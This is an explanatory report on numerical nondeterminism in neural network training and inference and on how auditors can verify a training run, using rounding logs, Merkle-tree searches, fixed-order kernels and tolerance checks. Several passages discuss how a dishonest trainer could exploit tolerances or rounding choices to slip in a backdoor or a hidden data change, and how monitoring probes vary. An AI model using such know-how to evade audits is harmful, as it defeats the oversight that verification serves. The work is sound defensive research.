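| Run | Shared with the original | Held-out loss | Average on ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three published runs (mean) | – | 2.6551 | 57.9% |
| Same-seed rerun 1 | Initial weights and data order | 2.6489 | 58.1% |
| Same-seed rerun 2 | Initial weights and data order | 2.6522 | 57.8% |
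| Partial rerun | Initial weights only | 2.6543 | 57.4% |
| Partial rerun | Data order only | 2.6480 | 56.8% |

Across DataDecide's datasets, runs with different seeds had a standard deviation of 0.0125 in loss and 0.58 points on the benchmarks, so none of these results is unusual. A verifier who compared scores would accept the honest reruns, but also a run with the wrong seed. A verifier who compared weights would find almost nothing in common between the honest reruns and the original.

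The paper's main finding on safety behaviour is that models from separate pretraining runs differ noticeably in when they refuse requests, even with the same data and safety training, and that reusing the seed makes them only slightly more alike. This is closer to the ResNet-14 result, where fixing the seeds hardly reduced churn, than to the ResNet-32 result, where fixing them halved it.

These full-length reruns all repeat a single seed on a single dataset, and a billion parameters is small for a language model. Repeating larger runs takes a lot of compute. According to the same paper, Madaan and colleagues (2025) pretrained ten models with 7 billion parameters, using about 15,000 GPU-hours for each, but those runs had different initial weights, so they don't isolate numerical noise.

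### Repeating only the later training

Post-training is the further training that teaches a pretrained model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Repeating it with the same seed did not give bit-identical results either. In short tests, the losses of two such runs matched for the first two steps and differed at the third. But the finished models were much closer to each other than the models from repeated pretraining runs were.

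When the researchers repeated all of post-training with the same seed, the two models ended 6.4 apart in plain weight distance. Changing the order of the training examples moved them 34.3 apart. The researchers also repeated post-training for twelve models with the work divided differently among the GPUs, which changes the rounding. The average distance was 9.0, and refusal rates changed by at most 2.2 points on any of seven test sets.

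The runs had plenty of time to separate, since the first stage of post-training alone takes about 13,000 steps. They probably stayed close because they started from the same trained model and used a low learning rate. In the fine-tuned ResNet-50s, the size of a disturbance barely affected the final distance, but in these language model runs a verifier could use weight distance to tell a rounding difference from a change in data order.

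Weight distance also helped the researchers find an error that average scores had not revealed. They tried to reproduce Ai2's post-training of another model, OLMo 2 1B, starting from the pretrained weights named in Ai2's documentation. Their model's refusal rates were within 3 points of Ai2's on all seven test sets. But across individual prompts, the two models' refusal rates correlated at only 0.81, compared with 0.93 for two of the researchers' own models trained with different seeds.

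The models differed because Ai2 had started from a different pretrained checkpoint. After the first stage, the distance between the weights of the researchers' model and Ai2's was 4,955, while the researchers' own two seeds were 42.6 apart. When the researchers started from Ai2's checkpoint, the distance to Ai2's model fell to 15.6. The original mismatch had been visible in both output agreement and weight distance, but not in an aggregate metric.

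### Different texts from the same weights

A language model writes one token at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, then adds one token to the text. With greedy decoding, it always adds the most likely token, so the same weights and prompt should produce the same text.

In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this with four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They ran each model in 12 configurations, varying the type of GPU (two types), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32 prompts). They also compared three number formats. BF16, the usual choice for running language models, keeps 7 bits after the leading digit, FP16 keeps 10, and FP32 keeps 23.

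The table gives the standard deviation across the 12 configurations on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition maths problems. The two DeepSeek models are reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer.

| Model | Accuracy, BF16 (points) | Accuracy, FP16 | Accuracy, FP32 | Answer length, BF16 (tokens) | Answer length, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 | 0 |
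| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 | 0 |

The standard deviation in the first row is 9.15 points, so the best and worst configurations must have been at least 17 points apart. The paper's abstract describes this row as "up to 9% variation in accuracy", which sounds like the size of that gap.

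However, the test has only 30 problems. If every answer were an independent coin toss, the standard deviation of accuracy would be 9.1 points, so the measured value is at the limit of what independent changes could produce. That value is also uncertain by about a fifth, because it was estimated from only twelve configurations. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1.0 points.

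The texts changed far more than the scores. Over 90% of the MATH500 problems got different texts in different configurations in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

These changes begin where two candidate words have nearly equal probability. In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another configuration, the probabilities were 46.64% and 46.65%, so the model wrote "have" instead, and the rest of its output built on that different wording. Such near-ties are common in reasoning models, and their long answers give them more opportunities to diverge.

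Averaging over many randomly sampled answers makes scores steadier. For the Qwen reasoning model in BF16, the standard deviation of average accuracy on AIME'24 fell from 1.7 points with 16 answers per problem to 0.4 with 64. In FP32 it was 0.7 points with 64 answers, so higher precision didn't clearly help with that many answers.

### Why the batch size matters

Yuan and colleagues attribute the differences to rounding that depends on how the GPU schedules its threads. Thinking Machines disputes this, because running a language model normally involves no operation whose result depends on which thread finishes first. The same batch of prompts gives the same output every time, so the differences come from changes in the batch.

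A server groups the prompts of many users and processes them together. If the batch is large, each GPU core can compute whole sums by itself. With a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and combine the parts, which changes the rounding. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, which a user can't control, so identical requests can get different answers. The 12 configurations don't settle the dispute, because Yuan and colleagues changed the batch size and hardware on purpose, and their results would look the same even if thread timing had no effect.

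Thinking Machines sent a 235-billion-parameter model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, using greedy decoding. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times, so at least 92% of pairs of answers differed. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, 992 of them went on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

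The company then wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add the numbers for each prompt in the same order regardless of batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. The table compares this remedy with two that use more precise arithmetic. Yuan and colleagues' LayerCast stores weights in 16 bits but converts them to FP32 for each calculation.

| Remedy | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
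| FP32 throughout | 2.2% of MATH500 problems got different texts | About twice the memory and time of BF16 |
| LayerCast | Under 3.4% got different texts | 34% less memory than FP32 |
| Batch-invariant kernels | 1,000 identical answers to one prompt | 42 seconds instead of 26 in a speed test |

Batch-invariant kernels guarantee identical results only on the same type of GPU with the same software. FP32 and LayerCast also reduce differences in results between GPUs, but may not eliminate them.

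Inference noise can also affect training. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on text it generated, so a rounding difference during generation changes the training data. The software that generates the text may also round differently from the software that updates the weights. In one experiment by Thinking Machines, training collapsed partway through when nothing corrected for this mismatch, but ran smoothly when the two programs gave bit-identical results.

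### Noise before and after the text changes

Once two texts differ, the models are responding to different inputs, so it is hard to tell how much of any later disagreement comes from rounding. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (*Beyond Reproducibility*, 2026) avoided this by comparing token probabilities only up to the first difference in the text. They ran each prompt 50 times alongside varying sets of other prompts, using four models on three NVIDIA GPUs and a Huawei chip.

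About 90% of the tracked probabilities varied by less than 0.01% across the 50 runs, while roughly 1% varied by 5% or more. The noise was substantial for tokens with probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9, and tiny for those near 0 or 1. The pattern was similar for all four models and all four chips.

The formula that produces the probabilities explains this. A model first gives each token a score z, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. A small change in a token's score changes its probability p by

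change in p ≈ p(1 − p) · change in z.

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a token with a probability of 50% and about 0.01 for one at 99%, so the same error in the scores changes the first probability about 25 times as much. Fu and colleagues found that the noise in the scores was similar for likely and unlikely tokens, as it must be for this explanation to hold. They therefore suggest that one could estimate how sensitive an answer is to noise from a single run, by looking for tokens with intermediate probabilities.

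They also found that noise increased with batch size, whereas Yuan and colleagues found more variation with smaller batches. The experiments varied different things, so a verifier shouldn't assume that either trend holds in general.

Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, separated the direct effect of rounding from the effect of changed text. He studied activation probes, small classifiers that take a language model's activations as input and are used by developers to monitor models. He trained 768 probes in one configuration to detect positive film reviews or spam messages, then tested them with other batch sizes and number formats.

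| Where the probe read the activations | Verdicts that changed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 0.08% | 0.04 |
| 20th generated token, all texts | 2.8% | 0.31 |
| 20th generated token, matching texts | 0.15% | – |
| 20th generated token, different texts | 12.9% | – |

Nearly all the churn came from changes in the text. The change in accuracy understated churn by a factor of two at the prompt and nine at the 20th token, because about as many verdicts switched from correct to incorrect as from incorrect to correct. Khatri compared the texts at only four positions, so some texts counted as matching may have differed between those positions.

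Scores can also hide changed answers in diffusion language models, which fill in masked text over several steps instead of writing tokens in order. In *Dataset-Level Metrics Attenuate Non-Determinism*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran one such model, LLaDA, in BF16, FP16 and a coarser 8-bit format. The standard deviation of accuracy across the formats was only 0.06 points on PIQA, a test of everyday reasoning, but individual answers still changed. On a question from another test about which trait a boy had inherited, the 8-bit version chose his scar and the other two chose his intelligence. The right answer was his height, so accuracy did not change.

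Fang and colleagues contrast the 0.06 points with a "sample-level" standard deviation of about 0.44. The second figure measures the spread between questions within one configuration, so it isn't evidence of instability. Any model that gets 73% of its answers right has a value near 0.44, even if it gives identical answers every time. The examples of changed answers are better evidence of instability, though they don't show how common such changes are.

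### Measuring agreement between text generators

How often two models write identical answers depends mostly on how long the answers are. Suppose two models would choose a different token at one position in 1,000, independently at each position and regardless of the answer's length. They would write the same 100-token answer 90% of the time and the same 1,000-token answer 37% of the time. With 10,000 tokens, they would match about once in 22,000 attempts.

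A better method is to give both models the same fixed text and compare their predictions for the next token at every position. For a text with tokens x₁ to x_T, the average disagreement is

(1/T) · Σₜ D( p_A(next token | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), p_B(next token | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) ).

Here p_A and p_B are the two models' probabilities, and D is any measure of the difference between them. If D is 1 when the most likely tokens differ and 0 otherwise, the result is ordinary churn. KL divergence also captures changes in probability that leave the top token the same. Neither model's choices affect the text, so a difference at one position can't cause differences later.

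Before comparing two models, a verifier should measure the noise floor by comparing one model with itself, using different batch sizes and any other hardware that might be involved. Khatri found that, with the weights fixed, changing the batch size changed the first generated token for 2.1% of prompts in BF16, 0.4% in FP16, and none in FP32. Liu and colleagues found 2.3% churn between two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model after disturbing its training, which would be hard to detect above a noise floor of 2.1%. FP32 would make the comparison much more sensitive. If the verifier compares probabilities instead of top tokens, the tolerance should be wider for mid-range probabilities, where the noise is greatest.

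This self-comparison sets the floor for deciding whether two models have the same weights. The verifier needs a separate floor, measured between honest retraining runs, to judge whether the models could have come from the same training recipe. That floor could be much higher for pretraining.

Fixed text may contain few of the situations that a model creates for itself, such as the middle of a long calculation, so the comparison should also include texts that each model has written. Fixed text also doesn't show whether small differences in probability add up to different behaviour over a whole answer. A verifier can test this by sampling several answers to each prompt and comparing how often each model, for example, solves the problem or refuses.

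Those rates contain sampling luck, so even two copies of the same model will not match perfectly. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* uses a standard correction for this:

corrected correlation = r / √(ρ_A · ρ_B).

Here r is the correlation between the two models' rates across prompts. Each ρ is a model's reliability, the correlation we would expect between two separate sets of answers from that model. The researchers estimated it by comparing the odd-numbered answers with the even-numbered ones and adjusting for the smaller samples. In the twelve repeats of post-training, r averaged 0.945, the models' reliabilities were between 0.935 and 0.953, and the corrected correlation was 0.9999. The uncorrected correlation was lower because the researchers drew only 20 answers per prompt, not because the repeats had changed the models.

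## What an auditor can compare when checking a training run

A verifier who compares outputs or weights has to know how far apart honest reruns usually end up. Srivastava and colleagues tried to make this unnecessary with a scheme in which an honest rerun matches the original bit for bit, even on a different type of GPU. Any difference then means that one side departed from the agreed training.

### Three graphics cards, three models

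The researchers used three NVIDIA GPUs, the A40, the Titan XP and the RTX 2080 Ti. They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, reaching 90.7% accuracy, and fine-tuned the 117-million-parameter language model GPT-2 on 1.1 million tokens of Shakespeare.

All the runs used the same software version, seed and deterministic settings. Repeated runs on one type of card gave identical models, but runs on different types gave models whose weights grew further apart as training went on.

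Besides rounding differently, the cards could produce different random numbers from the same seed. Their lists were identical up to a length of 40,960, but an older card differed from the rest at 40,961, and the RTX 2080 Ti did too at 69,633. Dropout in GPT-2 needs longer lists than that, so the researchers assembled them from shorter ones. Otherwise the trainer and the auditor would have dropped different units, which is algorithmic noise.

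### Copying the trainer's rounding

In the scheme's first step, the trainer and the auditor both compute more precisely than the finished model requires. If the client wants 32-bit weights, they calculate in 64 bits and round the output of every layer to 32 bits, both in the forward pass and when computing gradients. Two GPUs that add numbers in different orders get 64-bit results that differ mostly in the last digits, and rounding usually discards those digits.

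Rounding doesn't always remove the small differences between the trainer's and auditor's results. For example, suppose both round to whole numbers. If the trainer's GPU computes 7.4999 and the auditor's computes 7.5001, the first rounds to 7 and the second to 8. When researchers tried rounding alone, the models still diverged.

The trainer therefore keeps a log of rounding directions for the auditor to copy. In the example, the trainer logs "down", and the auditor rounds 7.5001 down to 7. But copying every direction would create new errors. If the trainer gets 7.0001 and the auditor gets 6.9999, ordinary rounding gives 7 for both, but an auditor who copied the trainer's "down" would round 6.9999 down to 6.

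To prevent this, the trainer logs a direction only when its value is farther than a threshold τ from the number it rounds to. Otherwise it logs "ignore", and the auditor rounds normally. The threshold must be at least the gap between the two GPUs' results, and it must be below the halfway point by more than that gap. Here the gap is 0.0002, so any τ from 0.0002 to just under 0.4998 works.

Srivastava and colleagues searched for the highest safe τ for each operation, because a log with long stretches of "ignore" compresses better. The highest safe τ was 0.499 of the spacing between neighbouring 32-bit numbers for normalization layers, but 0.305 for a convolution, where results differed more between cards.

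### Finding the first mismatch

The trainer hashes the weights at regular checkpoints and arranges the hashes in a Merkle tree. Each hash in the bottom row represents one checkpoint, each hash above combines the two below it, and the root hash at the top depends on every checkpoint.

The auditor builds a tree of checkpoint hashes from the rerun, in the same way the trainer built one from the original run. If the two roots match, so does every checkpoint. If they differ, the auditor and trainer compare the hashes one level down, move to the first one that differs, and repeat. With 1,024 checkpoints this takes ten rounds. The search finds the first checkpoint that differs, so a judge only has to examine the training between that checkpoint and the one before it. A trainer who refuses to reveal a hash fails the audit.

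### What the log costs

The scheme worked for both tasks and every pair of cards. The table gives its costs for one training step.

| Per training step | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Log with one byte per entry | 456 MB | 92 MB |
| Log with five entries per byte | 105 MB | 22 MB |
| The same log after zip compression | 96 MB | 20 MB |
| Rounding corrections by the auditor | about 25 | about 21 |
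| Time without rounding or logging | 24 s | 8 s |
| Time for the trainer | 28 s | 11 s |
| Time for the auditor | 31 s | 13.5 s |

Five entries fit in one byte because each has three possible values, which gives 243 combinations, and a byte can hold 256.

The ResNet-50 run had about 78,000 steps, so its compressed log would take up roughly 7.5 terabytes, while the model's weights fit in less than 100 megabytes. The GPT-2 log would total about 43 gigabytes. Srivastava and colleagues point out that saving GPT-2 itself after every step would take 2.78 gigabytes each time, about 140 times as much as the log for one step. GPT-2's 117 million weights would take up only about a sixth of that at 32 bits each, so the log saves less space if a verifier would otherwise store only the weights. For the ResNet-50, the log for one step is about as large as the weights.

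Nearly all of this storage goes unused. In a typical ResNet-50 step, the auditor used about 25 of more than 400 million entries, but nobody knows in advance which ones it will need. Coarser rounding removed the need for corrections in these two tasks without hurting the models' performance, though it slowed training. It doesn't guarantee that corrections will never be needed, and missing even one could change every later hash.

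The table's time figures may also understate the scheme's slowdown relative to ordinary 32-bit training. The paper describes the baseline only as training without rounding or disk access, so the baseline may already include the slower 64-bit arithmetic.

### Who has to trust whom

The client needs at least one honest auditor, and the trainer must share the model's weights with that auditor. A cryptographic proof would remove the need for an auditor, but it is far slower. Srivastava and colleagues cite a proof system that took 22 minutes for one training step of a simplified image classifier on 16 images. Their own scheme took 6 seconds per step on a similar network.

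A dishonest trainer could also try to exploit the log. When the two GPUs' results fall on either side of a rounding boundary, the auditor rounds in whichever direction the trainer recorded, so the trainer has some freedom to choose among slightly different models. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the trainer couldn't use this freedom to insert a backdoor of its choice, because all of those models come from the agreed data and settings.

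They support the argument by comparing the effect of different GPUs with the effect of a different data order, using ten pairs of models for each.

| What differed | Distance between weights | Distance between outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Data order | 133.2 | 5.3 |
| Type of GPU | 1.1 | 0.26 |

If a client would accept any data order, the differences between GPUs should not be a concern, because they are much smaller than the differences between data orders. But these figures are averages over honest runs, and a trainer who deliberately selects rounding directions might produce larger differences. The researchers leave this question open.

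The same figures show that noise between GPUs is sometimes easy to tell from a change in data order, unlike in the long ResNet-14 runs. The two differed by a factor of about 120 in weight distance and by a factor of 20 in output distance. The paper doesn't specify which task produced the figures, so it is hard to tell how far they generalise.

### Fixing the order of addition instead

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the company Gensyn, describes RepOps, a library that performs additions in the same order on every device. In a matrix multiplication, each entry of the result is a separate sum. RepOps computes different entries in parallel but adds the terms within each entry in a fixed sequence. Honest reruns therefore match without a log.

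Verde is a procedure for settling disputes. A client gives the same job to two or more providers, and a referee with little computing power steps in if their results differ. The client gets the right result if at least one provider is honest.

The referee first looks for the training step at which the providers diverged. Each provider submits hashes of, say, 20 checkpoints. The providers then retrain the interval just before the first mismatch, saving 20 checkpoints within it, and repeat the process until they have narrowed the dispute to a single step. The extra training is 1/20 + 1/400 + … of the run, or about 5%. Using 100 checkpoints reduces this to about 1%, but for a model with 8 billion parameters the checkpoints would take up several terabytes.

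The providers then submit hashes of the inputs and outputs of each operation in that step, and the referee finds the first operation where the hashes differ. If the providers disagree about which operation comes next or what its inputs are, the referee can settle this from the model's specification and the earlier hashes. The referee has to repeat that one operation only if they disagree about its output.

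The client pays for the training at least twice, and if every provider cheats, the referee will accept a wrong result. The first version of RepOps added 67% to the training time of a billion-parameter Llama model on an A100 GPU and 374% on the older T4. It supported only 32-bit arithmetic and one GPU per provider.

Arun and colleagues criticise the rounding log because nothing guarantees that differences between GPUs will stay within the extra digits, and because the method requires higher precision, whereas developers usually train in lower precision to save memory and time. The first objection is fair, although the log worked in every pair of runs that Srivastava and colleagues tested. The second also applied to RepOps until Gensyn extended it.

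### A language model that anyone can replay

Open-1B, the auditable model from Donaghy and colleagues, has 1.61 billion parameters. Gensyn trained it on 400 billion tokens with 48 H100 GPUs and published a hash for each of the 80,957 steps and a full checkpoint for every 100 steps. The order of the training text doesn't depend on the number of GPUs, so a single NVIDIA card, ordinary processor or Apple computer can work through the 48 GPUs' shares in turn, add up their gradients in the original order and get the same bits.

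The training took about 28 days. Ordinary PyTorch software processed 1.136 million tokens per second on the same cluster and would have finished in about four days at that speed. Donaghy and colleagues put the slowdown at about fivefold, but that excludes hashing, which took roughly 6 seconds per step. With hashing included, the slowdown is 6.7-fold. The company made all of these measurements itself.

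To recover some of the speed lost to reproducibility, Gensyn did most of the calculations with 8-bit integers. By the end of training, the loss differed by about 0.2 from that of a 16-bit PyTorch version with the same recipe, which is far more than a change of seed usually alters a language model's loss.

Replaying the full run on one H100 would take almost two and a half years. This assumes that one H100 works at an eighth of the speed Gensyn measured for eight, so that a typical step takes about 15 minutes. Gensyn therefore wants many auditors to check a part each. About 810 people with one H100 each could replay the training between all the published checkpoints in a day or two.

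Auditors have to check nearly every segment to rule out a small manipulation. If a trainer altered a single step and published the resulting hashes, every other step would still replay correctly from its starting point. Auditors who checked a random tenth of the segments would miss the altered step nine times out of ten.

### Putting four checks through the same test

An auditor can check a training claim with any measure from the earlier experiments that accepts honest reruns and rejects runs with undeclared seeds or data.

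An auditor who compares only aggregate metrics, such as accuracy or loss, will accept honest reruns. But when a billion-parameter language model was pretrained repeatedly, the auditor would also have accepted runs with the wrong initial weights or data order. These metrics can expose a trainer who stopped far too early or delivered a much weaker model, but not one who made a small change to the data.

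Output agreement can do better, depending on the training recipe. A verifier who wants to tell two churn rates p₁ and p₂ apart needs approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

test inputs for each rate. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time and detects a real difference 80% of the time (the 5% level with 80% power). The results below are arithmetic based on the churn figures from the two CIFAR-10 studies, and they ignore variation between pairs of runs.

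| Churn between honest reruns | Churn to tell it apart from | Inputs needed for each rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7% (ResNet-32) | 7.7% (wrong initial weights) | about 520 |
| 3.7% (ResNet-32) | 5.9% (wrong data order) | about 1,500 |
| 10.5% (ResNet-14) | 10.7% (everything different) | about 370,000 |
| 3.7% (ResNet-32) | 3.71% (hidden change to 1 input in 10,000) | about 56 million |

The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, which is plenty for the first two comparisons. The third would need 37 times as many. Even that might not be enough, because churn varies from one pair of runs to another. If the true rate varied by 0.2 points, the verifier would need more reruns, and extra images would not help.

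The last row shows the most serious problem for a verifier who suspects tampering. A change that affects one input in 10,000 can move churn by at most 0.01 percentage points, however harmful it is. A random test set of 10,000 inputs has a 37% chance of containing none of the affected ones.

The check is much easier if the verifier can name the inputs that matter, such as 20 requests that the model should refuse. If honest reruns changed each answer 3.7% of the time, independently, one changed answer would prove little, but five or more would change in only about one honest rerun in 1,500. Assuming independence is risky, though, because answers to similar inputs often change together, as McCoy and colleagues found with their reworded sentences. The verifier should therefore measure the noise floor on the named inputs themselves.

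*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes a scheme for checking that a trainer did the work by comparing model weights. The trainer saves checkpoints and records which examples it used at each step. The verifier retrains the intervals in which the weights moved most, starting each from its saved checkpoint, and accepts the proof if the resulting weights are within a distance δ of the trainer's. This tolerance must be larger than the biggest error in an honest repeat and smaller than the distance between two unrelated models. When a full ResNet-20 run on CIFAR-10 was repeated with the same initial weights and batches, the distance between the two final models was 0.955 times the distance between unrelated models, which leaves almost no room for δ. For a single repeated step, the ratio was 0.001. The method therefore depends on short intervals, and later work found that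 dishonest trainers could exploit the tolerance.

For a finished model, a large weight distance is ambiguous anyway, since symmetries can move the weights without changing the outputs.

Bit-identity rejects any change to the weights, even one that affects only one input in a billion. To accept honest reruns on different GPUs, it needs the rounding log, RepOps or something similar. A mismatch doesn't show whether the difference is harmless, because one flipped bit and a deliberate backdoor both produce a different hash. A match confirms that the trainer used the declared data, but those data may be biased, as Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge.

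The table shows how each check handles three questions a verifier might ask.

| Verifier's question | Aggregate metric | Output agreement | Weight distance | Bit-identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was it the same computation? | Accepts honest reruns, but also wrong seeds and small changes to the data | Rejects wrong seeds for some recipes; misses rare changes | Useful over short segments from a shared checkpoint | Rejects any change to the weights; accepts honest reruns only if the arithmetic is reproducible |
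| Is the general quality the same? | Accepts equally good models and rejects clearly worse ones | May reject an equally good model that makes different errors | May reject an equally good model with distant weights | Rejects every model except an exact copy |
| Is the behaviour the same on named inputs? | Too coarse to tell | Suitable, if honest reruns agree on those inputs | Can miss a small edit aimed at those inputs | Accepts an exact copy; a mismatch doesn't show which answers changed |

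### When a tolerance is the better choice

Exact checks are the only ones here that can rule out a small hidden change, but the developer has to prepare for them. An auditor can't apply them to a model whose developer kept no log and used ordinary software, as is the case for most existing models. The auditor may also lack the original hardware, as did the researchers who repeated Ai2's pretraining.

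The other reason is time, since a developer who could train a model in four days may not agree to spend 28. The gap could shrink, because Yang and colleagues report that fixed-order kernels for running language models are only about 20% slower than NVIDIA's own matrix multiplication. However, those kernels are not guaranteed to produce the same bits on an Apple laptop.

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case for tolerances, with a system for checking the outputs of finished models. The provider runs ordinary software on any GPU. If a challenger disputes the result, the two sides narrow the disagreement down to a single operation, as in Verde, but accept small differences along the way. The system then checks that operation against either the largest error that rounding could cause or a limit based on measurements from four types of GPU. The measured limit is 100 to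 1,000 times tighter for language models and other transformers.

TAO added 0.3% to the response time of a language model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers also attacked their own system by making changes small enough to stay within the limits. Up to 2.4% of these attacks succeeded against the theoretical limits and none against the measured ones, which did not reject any honestly computed results.

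Those tests covered only finished models, where a rounding error can grow only during a single pass through the network. In training, an error carries over to the next step, and in the one-bit experiments even the smallest possible change eventually produced a very different model. A training check would therefore have to apply its limits within short segments that start from a shared checkpoint. But a trainer might still steer the model over thousands of steps while staying within the limits at each one, which the attacks on TAO did not test.

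A verifier might eventually get exact results without slowing the trainer down. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) reproduce the matrix multiplications of NVIDIA's tensor cores on an ordinary processor. They fed the chips specially chosen numbers to work out the order in which the chips add, how many digits they keep and when they round. In extreme cases, different chips can give very different results. Multiplying the same two short lists of numbers gave 0 on one chip and 0.0020 on another.

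The Hawkeye simulator reproduced GPU results bit for bit in tests with 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on three generations of GPU. The trainer can use ordinary kernels and doesn't have to keep a log, and the auditor needs to know only which GPU the trainer used. But Hawkeye simulates only matrix multiplication. To replay a whole training step, an auditor would also have to match every other operation and the order in which the software combines the results. The replay would also have to run on a processor much slower than the GPU being simulated.
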